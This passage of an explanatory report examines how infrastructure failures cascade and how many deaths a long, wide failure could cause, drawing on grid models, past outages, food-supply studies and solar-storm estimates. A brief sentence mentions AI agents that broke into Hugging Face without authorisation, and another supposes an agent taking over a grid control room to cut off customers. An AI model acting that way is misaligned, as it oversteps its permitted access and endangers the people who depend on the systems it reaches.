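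The limit is lower when several banks suffer losses at once. If p now stands for the number of banks that suffer a loss, dense links become dangerous when the loss at each exceeds n(a − v)/p. In the example, the limit is 30 if one bank suffers a loss but only 6 if five do. A continental blackout would probably hurt many banks at once, as factories closed and borrowers stopped repaying their loans, so even moderate losses at each bank could make dense links dangerous.

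A missed payment during a blackout might be only a delay, though, rather than a loss of this kind. A bank with plenty of money but no working data link can pay when the link returns. Governments could postpone deadlines, and central banks could lend to banks that were temporarily short of cash. The model leaves out these responses, which could prevent many of the failures it predicts.

Financial losses from the blackout could also spread to other continents, because banks on both sides of the Atlantic owe each other money. But a bank failure in Germany would stop a power station in Brazil only if the station's owners could no longer pay for fuel or repairs and their government didn't intervene. Models of bank defaults don't show how likely this is. If it didn't happen, the blackout might cause a worldwide recession without interrupting the electricity supply almost anywhere else.

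### Testing the network models on power grids

Buldyrev's model is topological, meaning it is based on the pattern of connections in a network. But when a power line fails, its current shifts to all the parallel routes at once, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than next to the first.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes, and removed up to ten nodes from each. They used the map of connections to measure the average distance between nodes and the share of generators that a typical node could no longer reach. They also measured the size of the blackout in a model that recalculated the flow of power after each failure.

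On average, the three measures showed similar trends, and attacks on important nodes did more harm than random failures. In individual cases, though, the share of unreachable generators was a poor guide to the size of the blackout (correlation 0.477). In many cases, the blackout was very large even though a node could still reach more than 90% of the generators on average.

The choice of measure also changes which nodes seem worth protecting. In the power-flow model, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. An earlier topological study, which measured use differently, had suggested that attacks on lightly used nodes could be especially damaging. A government that took that conclusion literally might have protected the wrong substations.

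Simple topological models can also greatly understate the danger to a grid on its own. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, ten random failures blacked out a fifth of demand, although ten nodes were at most 3% of any area they studied. Losing 3% of the nodes in a single random network with four links per node would hardly affect the rest.

Buldyrev's formula may be too pessimistic about two networks that depend on each other. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) examined this using a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of about 2.42 links per node. Under the formula, two fully dependent random networks need an average of at least 2.4554 links per node, so a pair as sparse as the Polish grid would have no working cluster even before an accident. Real grids this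 sparse work because engineers don't connect them at random.

Korkali and colleagues added a communications network with nearly the same layout as the grid and varied the share of nodes linked between the two. They removed 5% of the nodes at random, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting, and measured how often the system could still supply at least half of the original demand. The effect of more connections depended on what happened when power or communications failed locally.

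| Version of the model | When a place loses power | When its communications fail | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Batteries keep its communications working | Doesn't arise | Large blackouts become less likely |
| Intermediate | Its communications may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand cut off | Operators can't monitor or control that part of the grid | Large blackouts become less likely |
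| Vulnerable | The same as in the intermediate version | Local power generation and supply also stop immediately | Large blackouts become more likely |

In the ideal and intermediate versions, a central control room could see which lines were overloaded and cut some demand or generation before more lines disconnected. Buldyrev's model leaves out this benefit, so connections in it can only do harm. Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable version unrealistic, because a substation that loses its data link usually keeps running, although operators can't see or control it. Most control networks for high-voltage grids also have batteries and don't use the public internet.

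This is strong evidence against the general claim that more connection means more fragility, but it doesn't support the opposite rule either. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) used a different model, of linked power grids, and found that a moderate number of connections reduced the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other network could take some of its extra load. Too many connections made large cascades more likely again. In Korkali and colleagues' models, the best arrangement was always either no connections or as many as possible. The results differ partly because a second power grid can share load, while a communications network helps operators control that load.

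Korkali and colleagues also made some favourable assumptions. In their model, control room operators choose the best available response every minute, whereas tired operators with faulty readings might choose badly. The initial failures are random, so the model leaves out attackers who try to use the control network against the grid. They acknowledge that automation could let a cyberattack reach more critical equipment, and an agent that took over the control room could cut off customers with the same commands that operators use to save the grid.

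Each simulation covers at most 30 minutes, which is the most important limitation when applying the results to a global catastrophe. Communication failures may do little to widen a blackout in that time but still make it last longer. During the Italian blackout of 2003, they reportedly slowed the restoration of power. Korkali and colleagues sensibly recommend reliable backup power for critical equipment, including batteries for traffic lights on important roads. In a blackout that lasted for weeks, those batteries would eventually run down, and engineers might lose contact with the substations they were trying to restart. The simulations are too short to show whether engineers could restore power before that happened.

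## What have real infrastructure failures shown?

Real infrastructure failures have tended either to affect a wide area or to last a long time, and have hardly ever done both. When the power fails across a whole country, engineers usually restore it within a day or two. The blackouts that lasted for months stayed in one region, and people elsewhere helped to end them. The financial crisis of 2008 was worldwide and its effects lasted for years, but electricity, water and card payments mostly kept working. In November 2026 five large American organisations had failures within six days, and many people suspected a common cause.

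### Five failures compared

| Case | Trigger | Spread | People affected | Duration | Deaths | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Losses on US mortgages, then the failure of Lehman Brothers | From banks to credit, trade and jobs | People in most countries | Months of panic, years of lost income | Roughly 4,900 extra suicides in 2009 | Central bank lending and government rescues |
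| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | From power to water, phones and health care | About 3.3 million | Up to 11 months | About 2,975 | Crews, equipment and money from the US mainland |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update to security software | Airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time | Users of 8.5 million computers, and their customers | Hours to about ten days | None confirmed | The company withdrew the update, and technicians repaired computers by hand |
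| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Excess voltage | From power to trains, phones and payments | Nearly 60 million | Up to about 16 hours | About eight reported | Disconnection from France, then power from France and Morocco |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Missile and drone attacks | From power to heating, water and industry | Tens of millions | Years, mostly as rolling power cuts | No reliable separate count | Repairs, air defence, imported power and donated equipment |

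The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with rising voltage on the Spanish grid, whereas the imagined continental blackout began with overloaded lines. Some generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Official European investigators called this a cascade of excess voltage. The lines to France then disconnected automatically, which left Spain and Portugal without power but protected almost everyone else in Europe. Engineers later used the lines from France and Morocco to restart the grid, which shortened the blackout.

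The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, because the affected computers all ran the same security software and received the same bad file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers could no longer start. Many needed a technician to repair them in person, so repairs took far longer than withdrawing the file.

The 2008 financial crisis spread furthest, but through money and trust. Banks stopped lending because they couldn't tell which of their partners would fail next. The US Federal Reserve lent other central banks more than $500 billion so that foreign banks could get dollars, and governments rescued many lenders. World output still fell in 2009, and a study of 54 countries by Chang, Stuckler and colleagues estimated that about 4,900 more people died by suicide that year than expected from earlier trends. But the power stayed on, which suggests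 that a financial collapse needn't disrupt the electricity supply if governments act quickly.

Deaths from blackouts seem to depend more on how long the power is out than on how many people lose it at first. The Iberian blackout affected about 17 times as many people as the one in Puerto Rico, yet reporters linked it to only about eight deaths, several of them caused by generator fumes or candles. Hospitals can run on diesel for a day, but after weeks without power, people may lose access to clean water, dialysis, oxygen machines and cold storage for insulin.

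These death tolls are hard to compare directly. The 2,975 comes from a George Washington University study that Puerto Rico's government commissioned and accepted, and it estimates deaths above the normal number over about five months. A Harvard household survey gave 4,645, with a range from about 800 to 8,500. The government's original count, which was closer in method to the Iberian one, was 64. Some people also died in the storm itself, and blocked roads kept others from doctors who had power. Duration plausibly explains much of the difference, but five cases aren't enough to separate its effect from those of poverty, storm damage and counting methods.

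Ukraine is the best test of what happens when an adversary keeps attacking the repairs. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers there, but staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Russian missiles and drones did far more damage. From October 2022 they struck power stations and substations repeatedly, sometimes just after engineers had fixed them, and by 2024 Ukraine had lost more than half of its pre-war generating capacity. The grid kept working, with long power cuts. This is impressive evidence of resilience under attack, but Ukraine could import electricity from the European Union and receive transformers from countries that were not under attack.

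### Five outages in six days

On 12 November 2026 most users of Microsoft's business email lost access to their mailboxes. According to the company's explanation, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), engineers had introduced a defect in July with a fix to its gateway servers, which direct traffic to Microsoft's services. The defect appeared only under heavy load, when tasks on a server blocked one another until it stopped responding. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic for its Teams chat service to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason.

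None of this would have mattered much alone, as in Perrow's account of industrial accidents. But when American demand peaked, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A barrier meant to confine such failures to one group of servers didn't work. When engineers restarted servers, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

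Reports of the outage's length differ because they use different end points. Microsoft recorded 23 hours and 50 minutes of active impact, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), it declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, almost 36 hours after the impact began. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of that time. Microsoft found no business email that was permanently lost.

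International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes problems in more than 70 countries. Hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services were affected. Some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted. A late referral could shorten someone's life without anyone attributing the death to the outage. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the economic loss at about $7 billion. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how it redirects traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

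The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing equipment on an old copper line in El Dorado, Arkansas. As MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports, the network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, older equipment became unstable, and radio and radar feeds faltered at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the Arkansas site and another in Texas.

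The FAA stopped flights because it could no longer rely on the network, although parts still worked. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Controllers brought them down safely. The safety procedure kept a dangerous fault from causing anything worse than an expensive delay.

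Newspapers gave the length of the ground stop as four hours, more than four hours or nearly five. The trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 pm, about four and three-quarter hours later. But the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 pm, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera's reporting. By those times, the stop itself lasted four hours and 21 minutes.

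The numbers of cancelled flights also measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 12,462 | All operators on 13 November, according to the FAA |
| 9,082 | The major airlines' share of that total |
| 9,132 | 13 November, according to the tracking service FlightAware |
| More than 18,000 | Friday to Sunday, 13–15 November |

FlightAware's figure is close to the FAA's for major airlines, so the two probably count nearly the same flights. Since airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the Saturday, the three-day total most likely uses the narrower count too. The FAA says the ground stop didn't cause every cancellation on the 13th. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports over 1.5 million disrupted passengers.

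In January 2023, contractors accidentally deleted files from a system that warns pilots of hazards, causing a nationwide stop of about 90 minutes, as Schaper (2023) reported in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*. Airlines cancelled about 1,300 flights. The 2026 stop was roughly three times as long, but airlines cancelled about seven times as many flights that day. This may be partly because it fell on a Friday afternoon, which left less of the day for recovery.

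Nobody has settled who was at fault. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in a preliminary account reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* that a technician failed to install the router in October, then returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. A flood of signals then spread from a backup copper line. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which made the older routers, says the two types can work together if engineers integrate them properly, according to a report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy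 Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had its own disruption on Monday 16 November. It blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems and said transactions were posting normally by about 6:30 pm Eastern time, according to International Business Times' *US Bank Outages*. Customers of other banks also complained. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* explains that those banks were working, but payments to or from Chase were slow. Payments were delayed but not lost, and no bank failed as a result.

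On 17 November the US National Security Agency had trouble with the classified network its staff use to share information. The agency described a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance and said that its critical work continued. Reuters could not establish how long or how severe the outage was (*Classified US national security communications network hit by outage*). Two people familiar with the network told CBS News that it was running again, though staff were still staggering their arrivals in case too many people signed on at once (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

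Apple's systems failed on the same day, and the company blamed an internal update without saying which system it had updated. Its records show that users had trouble signing in to iCloud, its online storage service, for about four and a half hours, according to International Business Times' *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay*. All consumer services were back about an hour and a half later. Users also complained about Apple Pay, but Apple's status page listed no separate Apple Pay failure. Inside the company, the website that tracks outages also stopped working, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems after update caused internal, retail and iCloud*.

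### Did AI cause the outages through hasty patching?

The proposed link to AI starts with software flaws, which AI models can now find much faster than people can. Once a company publishes a patch (a correction to its software), attackers can study it to identify the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Operators therefore install patches within hours and test them less, and some patches cause failures.

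A rush to patch websites in October showed that this can happen. Researchers had used AI to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The FBI told operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update them immediately, according to Associated Press' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026). Some government services in Britain and Japan went offline as a precaution, and Finland's government website temporarily lost some content. But AI wasn't the only reason for the rush. The PHP Foundation admitted that people had known about the flaws since at least 2024, and blamed the delay on its own decision-making and lack of resources.

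Patching has increased. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys, which found that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, says that emergency patches often skip the full round of tests and change components that everything else depends on. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also said that patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. These statements make it plausible that hasty patching caused the outages, but a count of patches doesn't show how many were installed in haste or how many failed.

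| Outage | What had changed | Does hasty patching explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A fix that engineers rolled out over several weeks from July | Probably not |
| Air traffic control | A new router, to replace equipment on an ageing copper line | No, on the evidence so far |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software release that morning, according to an FBI official | Unknown, since the release may not have been a security patch |
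| NSA | Patches for the PHP flaws, according to the director of national intelligence and sources at CBS News | Probably |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update | Unknown |

Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* attributes the FBI official's remark about Chase to Fox Business. The NSA case is the strongest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the PHP patching and that this was what had happened at the NSA. But one source told the New York Times that the network had been unstable for weeks, according to Cox Media Group's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026). The patching could have caused the instability, since the urgent warnings about PHP went out almost four weeks before the outage, or the instability could predate the patching.

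Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected, and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, agreed that the available evidence pointed to separate events, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). This doesn't contradict Rubio's remark about patching, because two companies that each install a rushed patch under the same pressure can fail in the same week without either failure causing the other. Senator Mark Warner made roughly this argument when he said that AI was forcing organisations to fix flaws "often all at once", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

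In the same article T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occurred independently about once a month, five in one week would happen about once in 4,000 years, but if they occurred once a week, it would happen about once in five years. Nobody has given a reliable figure for how often they occur, and any figure would depend on what counts as a large outage. A former intelligence official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's trouble would probably have gone unreported at any other time. If so, it was counted among the five partly because the public was already anxious.

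Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, doubts that much about the recent outages is new. He notes that a longer Microsoft outage in September attracted less attention, and he blames decades of neglected repairs and the dismissal of experienced staff. Earlier failures fit his explanation well. CrowdStrike's bad update came in 2024, before the present rush. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes how, in September 2020, a hidden defect sent a Microsoft update straight to customers instead of to a test group, and the automatic tool for reversing it also failed.

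Old systems and faster patching could also cause outages together, because a rushed change is more likely to break a neglected system. By early December, however, no investigation had tied the whole group of outages to patching. The testimony about air traffic control was weak evidence against that explanation, since it concerned a bad installation and poor monitoring. A good test would compare failure rates after emergency patches with those after ordinary updates, across many companies. That would require companies to publish what they changed and when, and most said very little in November.

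### When people attack with AI

Human attackers also use AI, which is a separate problem from the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. The FBI warned in November that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool, since at least August to automate attacks on finance, energy, health care and other sectors. Obsolete (2026), a newsletter that wants AI companies to stop developing more powerful models, says that apparent amateurs used AI to hack more than 100 companies, in some cases for as little as $50 each. Cheap attacks matter even if most fail, because attackers can try far more targets.

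In October hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. Similar attacks followed in six more countries, according to Obsolete, though it is unclear whether the hackers used AI. Each shop was a small target, but the attack was serious because the same method worked in so many of them and damaged food rather than data.

Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity researcher at Purdue, argues in the Los Angeles Times that if small human errors can cause such large failures, deliberate attacks could cause them more easily. He is partly right, because an attacker can choose to strike several places at once during the busiest hour, while an accident happens that way only by chance. But Microsoft's failure required a hidden defect, a shift in traffic and missing capacity at the same time, and an outsider might have struggled to discover that combination,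 let alone create it. Defenders also use AI, and Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told The Business Times that it is more valuable to them than to attackers.

### Why the record says little about the extreme

Most of these failures ended because something important still worked. Puerto Rico could get help from the American mainland, Spain from France and Morocco, and Ukraine from most of Europe. During Microsoft's outage, British police could tell people to phone because the phones didn't depend on the same servers. The November failures also hardly overlapped. Microsoft's active impact ended about four hours before the air traffic network became unstable, and Chase recovered the evening before Apple and the NSA had their problems. Five failures in one afternoon would have been harder to recover from, particularly if engineers had needed email, flights or payments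 that were also down.

Two outages showed that difficulty on a small scale. Apple's staff lost access to the page that would have told them what was broken. In 2020, many of Microsoft's customers couldn't open the page with updates about the outage because it required them to sign in, and the sign-in system had failed. A phone call or another website could solve the problem in both cases, but in a wide blackout those might fail too.

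The record counts against the idea that modern societies collapse as soon as a major system stops. People in Spain waited out a day without power, and Ukrainians lived with power cuts for years. But in every case, much of the world outside the damaged region or failed system kept working, so these events can't show how people would cope if it hadn't. No failure has stopped essential services worldwide for months, so estimates of the deaths from such a failure have to rely on models and on assumptions about how long food, fuel and clean water would last.

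## How many people could a long, wide failure kill?

An infrastructure failure could kill 10% of humanity if it cut off power in most of the world's large countries for a year or more. A smaller failure could kill as many if it led to famine or war elsewhere. Models of the food supply suggest that the larger failure could cause famine. The death toll would depend mostly on whether survivors could still move food and get clean water.

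About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so the threshold is about 830 million deaths. The table shows what share of the people in each area would have to die to reach it, if nobody died anywhere else.

| Area without power | Population | Share who would have to die |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 million | Impossible, because too few people live there |
| Europe, including Russia | 745 million | Impossible, because too few people live there |
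| United States, Canada and Europe | 1.13 billion | 73% |
| India | 1.46 billion | 57% |
| Asia | 4.8 billion | 17% |
| The world | 8.3 billion | 10% |

A blackout across the whole of Europe could therefore not reach the threshold by itself, even if nobody there survived.

The failure would also have to last and leave nobody outside it able to help. In Puerto Rico, which had outside help, the hurricane and the long blackout killed roughly one person in a thousand. At that rate, about 7.5 million people would die worldwide, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

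### How a long blackout kills

A lack of clean water would be the most urgent problem in many cities, because water pumps, treatment plants and sewage works all need electricity. Once the tanks were empty, people would drink from rivers and ponds, and cholera and dysentery could spread quickly. Boiling the water or adding a little bleach would prevent many deaths, provided people had fuel or bleach and knew what to do.

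Some people would die sooner for lack of medicine. About nine million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks without insulin. That would be a terrible loss, but it is only about 0.1% of humanity. Cold would kill more people in winter, because most gas boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls.

Violence is harder to predict. After most disasters people help their neighbours, but months of hunger might change that. In Leningrad, hundreds of thousands of people starved to death during the German siege that began in 1941, yet the city's administration never collapsed.

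Everyone needs food and water, so hunger and waterborne disease are the likeliest ways for a blackout to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Could farms still grow enough?

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped with it. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. Using maps that divide the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across, they compared yields with the nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers used in each square. They also allowed for climate and soil. Their equation has the form

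ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is an input or a local condition and each β is its estimated effect. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, losses multiply. Going from the highest nitrogen use to the lowest costs a wheat field 45% of its yield, and doing the same with pesticides costs it 39%. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61 of its yield, or about 34%. This helps to explain why the predicted losses reach 75% in heavily industrial farming regions such as central Europe but are much smaller in most of Africa.

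Moersdorf and colleagues calculate that diesel stocks would run the world's farm machinery for about a year, but that farmers would have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides during that year. Electric irrigation pumps would stop immediately. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides and would depend on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

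| Crop | Average loss of yield in the first year | Average loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The share of people who starved could be smaller than the share of the harvest lost. The world's food reserves usually last four to seven months, and losing 37% of a year's harvest is like losing about four and a half months of normal supply, so the reserves might cover most of the first year's shortage if people could transport them. By the second year the reserves would be gone, but people could eat the grain they now feed to animals, which is roughly a third of the calories in the world's crops.

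The forecast may still underestimate the losses. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport survives, so that farmers get supplies and food reaches people. They had no suitable data on seeds, although most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year and may not have enough of the older varieties to replace it. They also left out farmers' knowledge, tools and the feed for working animals. They think that accounting for most of these omissions would raise the estimated losses, and cite an earlier estimate of 60%.

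Comparing places instead of following farms through a crisis is also a problem, because a farmer who uses no tractor today probably owns an ox and knows how to work with it, while a farmer in Iowa who lost a tractor would have neither the ox nor the skill. The model also makes an odd-looking prediction that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect comes from mismatched or uneven data.

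### Could the food reach people?

People in cities can go hungry even after a good harvest if the food can't reach them. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model that links the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tracks how shortages develop over time. They tested it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied it to the United States.

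In one scenario, a cyberattack badly damages the American grid and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. People eat much less, but there are probably still enough calories for everyone if they share the food fairly. In the other, a nuclear explosion high above the country damages the grid so badly that recovery takes a year, and famine could follow.

The death toll depends a lot on how fairly people share food. If ten people have just enough food for ten, and five of them take one and a half rations each, the other five must live on half a ration each. The test against Venezuela is also limited, because those blackouts lasted days, and a model that predicts the first week well could be wrong about the tenth month.

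Dependence on computers would probably make it harder to distribute food. *What happens when the machines stop* describes simulations of two long blackouts, in which the food system performed much worse in highly digitised societies. This supports Manheim's worry that people may lose the ability to return to older methods.

Neither food model gives much weight to what people might invent or improvise. Farmers could grow more beans to add nitrogen to the soil, bring unused land into production and recruit millions of people who had lost their jobs. *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, in Advanced Science News, quotes a comment that farm households respond to economic incentives. Governments could also reserve diesel for food lorries, or move people closer to the grain.

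*Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concludes that methods that need no industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. It doesn't show that frightened people without phones would organise this production in time. Whether they did could depend largely on preparation. David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes such preparation, helped to write both of the models above, so their warnings are not fully independent of each other.

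*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines almost the opposite disaster, in which farming stops but infrastructure survives. The United States has much more stored food per person than most countries, so it would have longer to develop alternative foods. After an infrastructure failure, it would have both the same stores and its fields, but it couldn't rely on factories to make food from gas or wood.

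### How likely is a severe solar storm?

In March 1989 a solar storm collapsed Québec's grid in about ninety seconds and left more than six million people without power for about nine hours, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026). *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review, suggests the speed of the collapse probably saved Québec's transformers from overheating. A storm that destroyed many large transformers would be far worse, because manufacturers build most of them to order and take 12 to 24 months to deliver one.

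Experts disagree about how many transformers a severe storm would destroy. John Kappenman, an engineering consultant, simulated a repeat of the 1921 storm and concluded that it could damage or destroy more than 300 in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's standards, said in 2012 that a storm would cause only temporary instability. According to the review, Kappenman's code was private and NERC didn't test its model against past storms, so outsiders can't easily check either conclusion. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) gives a newer estimate for a storm expected once in 250 years.

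| Estimate for the United States | People without power | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Kappenman, 2008 | 130 million | Full recovery in 4 to 10 years, according to the National Academy of Sciences |
| NERC, 2012 | No figure | Short |
| Lloyd's insurance market, 2013 | 20 to 40 million at risk | Up to one or two years |
| *Major Space Weather Risks*, 2024 | 5.7 million | Not estimated, but about $2 billion lost each day |

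The 2024 figure is a lower bound because it includes only overheated transformers, leaving out cascades and the kind of voltage collapse that blacked out Québec. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) found that a plausible storm would cost New Zealand between 0.2% and 0.98% of a year's economic output if nobody took precautions, which is a serious loss but far short of a collapse.

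The chance of such a storm is also uncertain. The best-known estimate, by Peter Riley in 2012, is 12% per decade for a storm as large as the one in 1859. Roodman (2015), in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, objected that Riley had assumed a pattern in which extreme storms are fairly common.

Estimates of how rare extreme storms are depend heavily on the pattern assumed. Suppose that storms stronger than 200 units are a tenth as common as storms stronger than 100. If every extra 100 units makes storms ten times rarer (an exponential pattern), storms above 800 are ten million times rarer than storms above 100. If every doubling makes them ten times rarer (a power law), they are only a thousand times rarer. Roodman found that an exponential pattern fitted the records better, and estimated the chance of another storm like the one in 1859 at 0.33% per decade.

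Roodman later decided that his method worked badly with so few large storms. The main record begins in 1957, and its largest storm, in 1989, measured 589 nanotesla, compared with an estimated 850 in 1859. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (2017) he raised his estimate to 0.70% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 11.6%. Over a century, that gives a risk of about 7%, while Riley's estimate of 12% per decade gives 72%. Riley's estimate is just above the top of Roodman's range, so the records only narrowly exclude it.

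These are the chances of a large storm, and most large storms might not cause a catastrophe. Roodman put the chance of a catastrophe well under 1% per decade, but wrote in *Coming down to earth* (2015) that he couldn't rule out "a blackout spanning states and lasting months". That seems sensible. Even Kappenman's figure of 130 million people is less than 2% of humanity, and the strongest currents usually occur far from the equator, which would spare many of the most populous countries.

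### Nuclear explosions, pandemics and cyberattacks

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and drive harmful currents through power lines. The explosion itself needn't hurt anyone on the ground. The 2019 review compares three studies of what the slower part of the pulse would do to the American grid. One from 1991 predicted little damage, one from 2010 predicted the collapse of the whole grid, and one from 2017 predicted damage to a few widely scattered transformers. The industry paid for the 2017 study, and critics say it underestimated the threat. Governments stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere decades ago, so an experiment is unlikely to settle the question.

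Moersdorf and colleagues point out that a pulse would mainly affect the countries at war and their neighbours. Blacking out most of humanity would take several explosions over different continents, and a war that included them would probably kill many people in other ways.

A pandemic could reach every country. If it were deadly enough, people who run power stations and water plants might stay at home, and equipment would fail for lack of maintenance. Moersdorf and colleagues say that the disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19. Governments could house essential workers at their plants with food and protective equipment, which would help most at plants that need only a few people to run. The disease might also kill a tenth of humanity by itself, in which case infrastructure failure would add to a death toll that had already crossed the threshold.

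Cyberattacks have so far caused much smaller blackouts than this. To cause a failure this large, an attack would have to succeed against many separate grids, which use different equipment and have staff who can operate some of it by hand. Software shared between grids makes this easier, and repeated attacks on repairs could prolong the blackout. But if most transformers survived, engineers could restore some power within weeks.

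These triggers therefore tend to cause failures that are limited in either duration or reach. Solar storms and nuclear explosions can destroy equipment that takes years to replace, but they are unlikely to black out every continent. Pandemics can affect every continent, and cyberattacks conceivably could, but both would probably leave more equipment usable.

### Volcanoes near trade routes

Where a trigger happens can also matter. Researchers on global catastrophe usually study volcanic eruptions that reach 7 or 8 on the volcanic explosivity index, a scale on which most steps mean ten times more erupted material. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) draws attention to eruptions between 3 and 6, which are much more common and could do great damage if they hit where trade and communication routes are concentrated.

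Mani and colleagues identify seven of these "pinch points": Taiwan, the border between China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest. Taiwan makes many of the world's computer chips, and a large share of Asia's trade passes through the Strait of Malacca. According to European Scientist's *Small volcanoes can be just as dangerous as big volcanoes*, eruptions in that part of Indonesia could disrupt up to 40% of global trade.

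Mani and colleagues' main example is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which measured only 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. Its ash closed much of European airspace and delayed supplies around the world. They blame the choice of efficiency over resilience, much as Manheim does.

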